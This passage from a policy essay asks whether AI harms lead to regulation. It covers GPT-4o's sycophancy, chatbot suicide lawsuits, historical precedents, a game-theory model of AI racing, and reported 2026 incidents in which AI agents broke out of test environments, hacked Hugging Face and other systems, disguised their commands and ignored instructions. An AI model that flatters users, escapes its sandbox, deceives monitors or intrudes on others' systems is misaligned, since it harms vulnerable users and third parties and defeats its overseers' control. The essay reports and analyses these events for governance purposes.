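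The sycophancy episode is the clearest case of misalignment among the social harms so far. No criminal was involved, and OpenAI's published principles prohibited sycophancy, but training had taught the model to seek approval in ways that harmed the people it was supposed to help. The episode is only weak evidence of serious misalignment, since the model did not resist being withdrawn. It is better evidence of a problem with training models partly on human approval. Other developers also do this, and a more capable model could find subtler ways to win approval.

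The warning also came in time. Users complained, and within about a week OpenAI published a probable cause. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, but no law required either step. Sycophancy persisted that August, which suggests that restoring the old version hadn't fixed the underlying problem. By then many users had become attached to GPT-4o, and their objections when OpenAI tried to retire it gave the model a kind of influence of its own. In December 2025 dozens of American attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and asked for outside audits. Such a letter can precede a lawsuit, but it isn't legally binding.

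### Deaths, lawsuits and a law in California

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. The complaint alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this case and several like it.

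In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months and that the company had designed it to make users dependent. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in very long conversations. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

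Lawsuits contain allegations, and a death usually has more than one cause. Nobody knows how many people chatbots have harmed in this way, or how many they have helped. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would presumably have been in distress anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot. But at that scale, a small change in how a model responds could affect many vulnerable people.

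Whether these cases involve misalignment depends partly on what the companies intended. If a company wanted its chatbot to foster dependence, as the families allege, the chatbot worked as intended and the fault was a business decision. If the company wanted a helpful assistant but training produced one that agreed with people in crisis, the fault was misalignment. The second account may be less damaging to a company in court, but it should worry safety researchers more.

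California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect the following January. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

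An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted the unpredictable rewards that some apps use to keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. He said the stricter bill might amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

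### Which harms led to rules

Rules may have come fastest where people could identify a victim, and may have covered the particular harm rather than the general capability or the training method, but the dates in this record support only part of this.

| Event | Main official response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC ruling on AI voices in calls | 18 days |
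| Grok images, around New Year 2026 | Ofcom and European Commission investigations | About two and four weeks |
| Fake images of Texas pupils, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 months |
| Death of Garcia's son, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Letter from attorneys general | About eight months |

In these cases, existing legal authority predicted the speed of a response better than an identifiable victim did. The fastest rule followed calls that targeted thousands of mostly anonymous voters. The FCC could act in 18 days because it already had a suitable law from 1991 and an inquiry under way. Ofcom and the European Commission were also using powers they already had. Arup was an identifiable victim with a very large loss, but no comparable AI rule seems to have followed.

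Identifiable victims may matter more when a legislature has to pass something new. Families who could describe what had happened to a child campaigned for both statutes, and very few politicians want to defend fake nude pictures of schoolgirls. Political persuasion has no such victim, since nobody can identify a voter whose mind a chatbot unfairly changed. But the American constitution also strongly protects political speech, and politicians may want to use persuasive chatbots themselves. Two statutes aren't enough to separate these explanations, and the EU regulated manipulation without a famous victim.

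The claim about narrow rules is better supported, at least in the United States. The FCC ruling covers telephone calls, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing and removal, and SB 243 mostly covers disclosures and crisis protocols. None of them regulates how developers train models or requires tests for unintended goals. California's legislators removed draft provisions that would have regulated product design more extensively. The European laws are broader because they require companies to assess risks in advance, but a company could comply without finding out what goals its model has.

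An optimist can fairly say that institutions are learning. Regulators acted on Grok within weeks, and the FCC showed that an old statute can cover a new technology. Congress passed its first important law on AI-generated images almost unanimously, when it agreed on little else. Each response also leaves officials, lawyers and procedures in place for the next case. For harms that people cause with AI, this is real progress, and a narrow rule may be the right one, because removing a fake photograph doesn't require understanding a model's goals.

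But the optimists' larger argument depends on early harms leading to rules against misaligned systems, and the record there is discouraging. The harms that produced rules were mostly misuse, or were ambiguous. The sycophancy update showed unusually clearly that ordinary training can give a model an aim its developer didn't want, and the company itself explained how that had happened. The response was a quick repair, some voluntary promises and a letter. A pessimist would expect the same response to a more dangerous form of the problem, as long as the developer could remove the visible symptoms.

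The courts are the best reason to doubt that forecast. A plaintiff who claims that a chatbot is a defective product can examine how the developer trained it, which tests the company skipped and what its staff knew, and can force the company to hand over internal records. If juries began to award large damages for approval-seeking behavior, developers would have a reason to change their training even without a statute. Garcia's case had cleared the first obstacle to such a verdict, but the companies settled, so no jury will decide whether that chatbot's design was defective.

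## How an incident becomes a rule

The optimists are counting on what political scientists call focusing events, sudden and visible harms that put an issue on the political agenda. Researchers have studied since the 1980s why some of these events lead to new laws and others don't. Their findings bear on the optimists' third claim, that people will respond to early AI harms with rules strong enough to matter.

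### Problems, policies and politics

In a 1984 book about how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda, John Kingdon described three processes that run more or less separately. People notice problems. Specialists work out policies, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what officials are willing to do. A new law becomes likely when somebody joins a problem to an available policy at a moment when the politics is favourable. Kingdon coined the term "window of opportunity" for such a moment, which is usually short.

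Statistics about a problem often fail to open a policy window by themselves, but a disaster can help open one. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and narrows Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event into one that researchers can measure. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

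By this definition, the Hugging Face intrusion became a potential focusing event on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI admitted to it. The warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June didn't count, because nobody outside the company knew about them.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a standard example of an incident that led to a new law. After it, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that when an issue is very divisive, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution. They also cite research in which accumulated experience of a problem created opportunities to change policy, while single events tended not to. That should encourage optimists who expect many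 small AI harms instead of one dramatic one. But DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just put more money into existing programs.

Birkland has become more cautious over time. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) holds that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that events "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". Advocates bring solutions they already had and argue that the disaster would not have happened if the government had listened to them. Their opponents can succeed without winning the argument, so they try to delay action until the alarm has faded and people have begun to think about what the remedy would cost.

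*Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, points out that governments are bad at regulating abstract dangers in advance, which is what AI safety advocates have been asking them to do. After an incident, advocates can ask for a response to a failure that has already happened, and politicians might then be willing to discuss a pause or mandatory oversight.

### Grading a cyberattack

The 2026 analysis described earlier, written by supporters of a halt, tries to predict which AI events would work as warning shots. It roughly grades several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on seven criteria. It leaves an eighth, whether a policy is ready, ungraded because that depends almost entirely on what advocates have prepared rather than on the event. One kind it grades is a cyberattack in which AI plays a material part and people lose a service they depend on.

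| Criterion | What it requires | How the cyberattack does |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Well: attackers have already hit infrastructure without AI and other targets with it, though defenders may get strong AI early |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Well: such attacks need no ability that AI lacks today |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Passes easily, since people lose a service |
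| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Doubtful: attacks may get worse so gradually that people adjust |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Doubtful: experts and films have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People blame AI for it | Fairly well: an agent's speed can give it away |
| Produces backlash | People turn against further AI development | Poorly: people will probably want AI for defence |
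| Response available | A workable policy has well-placed advocates | Not graded |

Disruption that people notice in their own lives seems to leave a stronger impression than technical sophistication does. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply was technically harder than the one on Colonial Pipeline in the United States, but it left little impression outside the security profession. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers $4.4 million, and the attack led to queues at petrol stations, panic buying and the involvement of the White House.

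A cyberattack is also easier to trace to AI than an AI-assisted pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and even about where the 1918 influenza began. A pathogen designed with an AI's help might carry no sign of it, and the company holding the records that could prove the connection would have good reasons not to release them.

The checklist has weaknesses. It has no weights for its criteria and no minimum number that an event must meet. Its authors already believe that waiting for a warning shot is a mistake. The AI events they graded were also hypothetical, so nobody can check the grades. Past disasters are a better test because their outcomes are known.

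### A poisoned medicine

By the 1930s most people involved agreed that the American food and drug law of 1906 was out of date, but they fought bitterly over its replacement. During the five years the new bill spent in Congress, women's clubs campaigned for it and officials put together an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled.

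In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was saving many people from streptococcal infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) reports that the company released 240 gallons of the product without testing it for toxicity. No law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

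President Roosevelt signed the new act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The outcry had moved the bill through Congress and changed its contents, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how, after the act, the agency shifted from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs toward overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

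The 1938 drug law is the best precedent the optimists have, for its scope as well as its speed. Congress regulated the whole process that had let an untested product reach patients, when it could have just banned diethylene glycol in medicines. Optimists hope governments will do roughly the same with AI training and testing. Recent American rules on AI harms, by contrast, mostly cover the particular harm that prompted them.

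The deaths also led to a strong law without turning the public against drugs. Sulfanilamide was popular, and it had saved the president's son. Compulsory safety tests evidently don't require a backlash against the technology, though a halt may.

### A pipeline

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on March 15, 2022, ten months after the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24. The law had other causes too. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions the earlier SolarWinds attack and the fear of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine.

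Congress was therefore nearly as quick as it had been in 1938. But operators did not have to start reporting immediately, because Congress left the detailed rule to CISA. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that CISA had two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, which put the deadline in autumn 2025. That autumn, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported the first postponement. In February 2026 CISA asked for more comments. A lapse in its parent department's funding then delayed meetings with industry, and by July CISA was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

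CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). It was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), five and a half years after the attack. The rule only requires operators to report break-ins to the government, which is much less demanding than requiring them to prevent break-ins.

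The Transportation Security Administration did issue a narrower order quickly. Before the end of May 2021, it used its existing powers to require pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Similarly, in 2024 the FCC took 18 days to apply an old law to AI voices.

A similar timetable for AI rules would weaken the optimists' fourth claim, which is about timing. A director of robotics at Google DeepMind expects robots to enter daily life in five to ten years. If an AI rule took as long as the reporting rule, at least half of that time would pass before anyone had to obey it.

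### A pandemic

Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, well over 100,000 times as many as the elixir. Some scientists and officials suspect that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Even so, there has been no general halt to research that makes viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, an American executive order suspended federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments.

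DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event, even though it dominated the news and Congress's agenda. It built up over weeks, experts had long expected something like it, and it was everywhere at once. Early in 2021 they found little sign that governments were learning lessons they could apply to similar hazards, though it was too soon to draw a final conclusion.

For virus research in particular, the unresolved origin was probably a bigger obstacle, because people who disagreed about the cause could want opposite policies in response to the same deaths. The obvious remedy for a laboratory escape is to restrict laboratories, but if the virus came from an animal, the remedy has more to do with wildlife and markets, and restricting research might even slow work on vaccines.

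### What made 1938 different

| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Colonial Pipeline | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to statute | About 8 months | About 10 months | No general halt to risky research |
| Event to main rule in force | About 8 months | 5½ years and unfinished | None |
| Did people agree on the cause? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was a remedy ready? | Yes, after five years of argument | In outline, with details left to CISA | No agreed proposal |

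Three cases are weak evidence, especially when people remember them because of how they turned out. The rules also required very different things. A drug company could pass a safety test and go on selling drugs, but a halt would have stopped some virologists' work altogether.

The number of deaths doesn't explain the differences. A better explanation is that in 1938 people agreed on the cause, reformers had already spent five years on the arguments that usually take up a policy window, and the statute itself contained the essential requirement. After Colonial Pipeline, Congress acted within the window but left the hard choices to an agency that had to make them after public attention had moved on. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the politics were present in both cases, but the policy was much closer to finished in 1938.

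For AI, this implies that people who want a rule should draft it before the disaster, in enough detail that a legislature could pass it without a long second stage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI propose something similar on a much larger scale. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere if governments ever decide to. Governments could agree to build it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. But the paper lists about 400 open research questions, many of them about how an Off Switch would work, so the proposal is nowhere near as finished as the drug bill was in 1937. Compulsory testing before release would be easier to have ready, and it has the better precedent.

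### An audience that can recognise the warning

Even when a policy is ready, people need to understand why the event calls for it. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event warns only people already equipped to interpret it. In Elmore's model, they need to know beforehand that this sort of event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see what to do next.

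Elmore imagines an AI running intensive-care machines that decides to minimise costs and suffering by letting several thousand patients die. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad firmware update. A bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still listening want to debate whether the patients should have been on life support at all. When a similar story appears later, people worry less because they have heard it before.

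This scenario would also fail Birkland's test, because officials and the public would not discover the problem at the same time. Something similar happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face couldn't tell who or what had attacked it. If OpenAI had taken five months to come forward instead of five days, the public might have learned the cause as a correction to an old story.

Elmore's own conversion is the main positive example. ChatGPT's fluent conversation convinced Elmore, who knew a good deal about linguistics, that AI beyond human level would arrive within a lifetime, and Elmore gave up a career in another field to campaign. Hundreds of millions of other people saw the same chatbot and did not respond this way. Elmore also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively. Many safety researchers had expected such a result to stop everything, but they instead argued about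 whether it was what they had predicted.

As a campaigner, Elmore has an obvious reason to believe that campaigning is indispensable, and the elixir case suggests that Elmore asks too much of the public. Parents in 1937 didn't need a theory of drug regulation to be horrified that a medicine had killed children. Only a few legislators, officials and organisers needed one, and they already had it. A commenter on the essay also observed that ChatGPT had prompted a flurry of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

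So the argument is strongest for events whose cause is hard to see, which unfortunately include most of the events that would reveal misalignment. Anyone can understand a blackout, but people need some preparation to see why it matters that an agent wrote down that it had no permission and carried on. Preparing a few hundred well-placed people might be enough, and that is easier than educating a whole country.

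### More AI as the answer

People may also understand a warning and respond by building more of the technology. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Americans already knew that the Soviets had nuclear weapons and had tested a long-range missile that August, but the satellite made those facts frightening. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. By the standards of political science, Sputnik was a very successful focusing event, and it led the United States to race the Soviet Union.

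Anthropic followed the same pattern when it defended its releases after the 2025 cyber operation, and *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a similar call for better pandemic-defence AI after a bioweapon attack. War is especially likely to redirect pressure away from restricting AI. If a hostile country used AI to attack a power grid, most of the anger would presumably fall on that country, and few politicians would respond by immediately restricting their own AI companies. Armed robots that spare soldiers' lives could make voters want more armed robots.

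Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports a mild current example. In November, associations of infrastructure operators told Congress that AI threats made it urgent to renew a program through which companies share information about cyberattacks. The ten-year renewal they asked for is sensible, and it would put no limits on AI.

Much of this defensive work is worth doing. When criminals use AI to find flaws in software, defenders can respond directly by finding and fixing those flaws first, and AI may be the fastest way to do it. But defence is not a substitute for every other response. Patching its servers makes a company safer from criminals, but doesn't show it why its own agents ignore instructions. Barnett and Scher add that defence can't be relied on everywhere, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem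 much easier to use than to defend against.

Redirection may also stop working if attacks keep disrupting ordinary life despite heavy spending on AI defences, because people would start to doubt that more AI was the solution. Supporters of a halt concede this possibility, although it would require a lot of damage first. A shock can also lead to prevention when prevention is easy, as it did with the 1938 act. Nobody proposed stockpiling antidotes to poisonous elixirs, because testing drugs before selling them was clearly easier.

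### A race in which the disaster cancels out

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first posted December 2025, revised May 2026) that even if everybody understands the warning and nobody is distracted by defence, rivals racing to build AGI might not slow down, however terrible they now think a disaster would be.

Tan's model has two rivals, which are best thought of as countries. Whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe, and the winner gains a prize worth *V*. With probability 1 − *p* it is unsafe, and a disaster costs each rival *D*, including the one that held back. In the simplest version the loser gets none of the prize. The expected results are:

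- going first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Each rival compares the two by subtracting the lower line from the upper one. The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out, leaving *pV* − *I* as the advantage of going first.

For example, if *p* is 60%, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, going first is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 and coming second is worth −80. Both are losses, but going first is better by 50. If a warning shot convinces everyone that the disaster would be ten times worse, the values become −750 and −800, and going first is still better by 50. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as *D* grows, because a larger disaster makes deployment a worse bet without weakening the incentive to go first.

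The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on what the model leaves out, most importantly any way for a side that waits to stop its rival from deploying. If both could hold back, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan discusses a model by RAND researchers that allows for this choice and leads to nearly the opposite conclusion: when the expected cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, mutual restraint is stable. In the example, this is true when *D* is above 125. A warning shot that raised people's estimate of *D* from 100 to 200 would then turn a race that neither side could safely leave into one that both would leave if each trusted the other to do the same. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the decision to start a race, and that this race is already under way.

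The cancellation also requires the chance of safety, *p*, to be the same whoever deploys. Tan assumes that safety research improves with time, but the comparison holds *p* fixed at the moment of deployment. If delay raises *p* even modestly, the size of the disaster, *D*, can affect the decision again. Suppose that when one rival waits, the other deploys somewhat later and *p* has risen from 60% to 70%. When *D* is 200, the expected loss is 60 from coming second and 30 from going first, so going first is better. When *D* is 2,000, the expected losses are 600 and 750, so waiting is better.

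Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If each rival thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and the other's only 50%, going first gains an extra 0.1 × *D*. The gain is 20 when *D* is 200 and 200 when *D* is 2,000. A frightening incident would speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to keep the technology from a rival it considers careless. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work with a similar argument.

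Tan's case against warning shots has another gap. Tan treats a warning as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion mostly gives developers evidence of how likely their systems are to misbehave. That changes *p*, which doesn't cancel out. If *p* fell from 60% to 30%, the advantage of going first would fall from 50 to 20. Rivals in this example would still race, though less eagerly, and they would stop if *p* fell below 10%.

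Liability prevents the cancellation because only the rival that deploys pays it. If the first mover owes a penalty *P* when its system proves unsafe, the advantage of going first becomes *pV* − *I* − (1 − *p*)*P*, or 50 − 0.4*P* in the example. Any penalty above 125 makes it better to come second. Tan calculates that the penalty must equal 2*D* to make the rivals as cautious as a planner who cared about both of them, since the disaster hurts two parties. Sharing the prize would also help, because neither rival would gain by hurrying if the loser were sure of half.

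Nobody could collect a penalty if a disaster killed everyone, so Tan wants companies to deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Because this penalty would be certain, it could be smaller, and in the example any amount above 50 would be enough. Tan admits that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best against disasters that people would survive.

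The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor. One government can impose it on all the companies in its territory and order them all to wait, so the assumption that waiting never stops a rival no longer holds. Tan's pessimism therefore applies much less to a race among American companies than to one between the United States and China, where two governments that distrust each other would have to negotiate the penalty and a way to check for violations. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to bring about such measures. For that to happen, somebody would need to have drafted the treaty before the window opened.

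## The response to the 2026 intrusions and its speed

When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, no treaty was ready, and American and European officials had only a handful of reporting laws, a voluntary testing scheme and some draft bills. By early December, four and a half months later, several AI companies had changed how they train and test models, and members of Congress had written much tougher bills. But Congress had passed none of them, and the European Commission had not opened a formal case.

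Officials were soon responding to more than one intrusion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

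### Reporting laws that set the bar too high

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the main American law on the most capable ("frontier") models when the intrusions happened. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists what counts as a critical safety incident, and the final statute covers four kinds of event:

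- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

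The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, which rules out two of these. SB 53's description of catastrophic risk, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model "evading the control" of its developer. OpenAI's agents did both in July, but the harm fell far short of the statute's threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

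Only the clause on deception could plausibly apply, because it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. The clause is easy to overlook, and DWT's *california enacts ai frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, leaves it out. Some of the agents did disguise their commands. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an imaginary scorer, not their developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar, which seems right, though it is arguable that one has.

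Legislators in two states had tried to set a lower threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had almost the same clause when New York's legislature passed it in 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, now says it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

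New York's bill lost the clause between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. In a post that Booth quotes, Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the venture capital firm a16z. Bores wrote that the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, while the final one lets companies hide such events. Bores is not a neutral source, since the AI industry made Bores a prime target during an unsuccessful run for Congress. But the earlier version's wording supports the claim about disclosure. The claim about lobbying is harder to check, because New York adopted essentially California's definition, and a governor might want the two states' rules to match without any company asking.

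OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after it made the connection, so a duty to report would have made little difference at that point. It could have mattered much more in May and June, when agents were already reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. Under the lower reporting threshold, OpenAI would arguably have had to report that behaviour weeks before the break-in. It might still not have done so, because its on-call staff looked at the June activity and let the test continue, apparently without recognising it as an incident.

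The argument for a deadline is simpler in later cases. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting window to 72 hours. But they use essentially the same definition as SB 53, so a company in OpenAI's or Google's position could still say nothing.

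American law might still punish intrusions that companies don't have to report. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit because it requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and no person at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. On September 29, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's own computer-access law. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. A win would create something close to a binding rule for OpenAI without new legislation.

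### Brussels asks questions

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear whether the Act required this. Fischer and Presta note that under the Act, an incident is serious if it involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

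OpenAI has also reported an episode in May in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in September that this was "not the first time" people had lost control of AI agents.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. It found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered weren't enough, and by October it had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin,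 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and others have called this an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and that a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

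The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say it could instead treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the exemption covers such models, the EU's rules will apply fully only after the period in which dangerous behaviour is most likely to first appear. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, sees the same gap in most existing AI regulation.

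### What the companies promised

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new name for AI). Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports.

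The accord's advice to have a team look for gaps would have been useful to OpenAI in June, when such a team might have noticed that nobody was monitoring agents' reasoning on the hacking tests. But the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's decision to answer a run of safety failures with industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

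The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which is one part of the accord (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If the companies comply, they will have gone from no general commitment to a working audit requirement in about five months, which is faster than almost any statute. The accord contains no penalty for a company that doesn't comply.

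OpenAI's measures came sooner and were more specific. By August 26 it had locked away the weights of the model behind most of the attack, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. If the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the on-call staff's mistake of June 27.

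OpenAI also trains its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. These changes took weeks and addressed training as well as security, which makes them the best evidence so far for the optimists' belief that people learn from early failures. But OpenAI can withdraw them whenever it chooses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions". The delay removes one source of pressure, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

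Anthropic followed in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. In its reaction, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic would wait two to three weeks for each day of postponement. A company acting alone can improve its own practices during a pause, but it can't give the rest of the world much extra time.

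### What Congress has proposed

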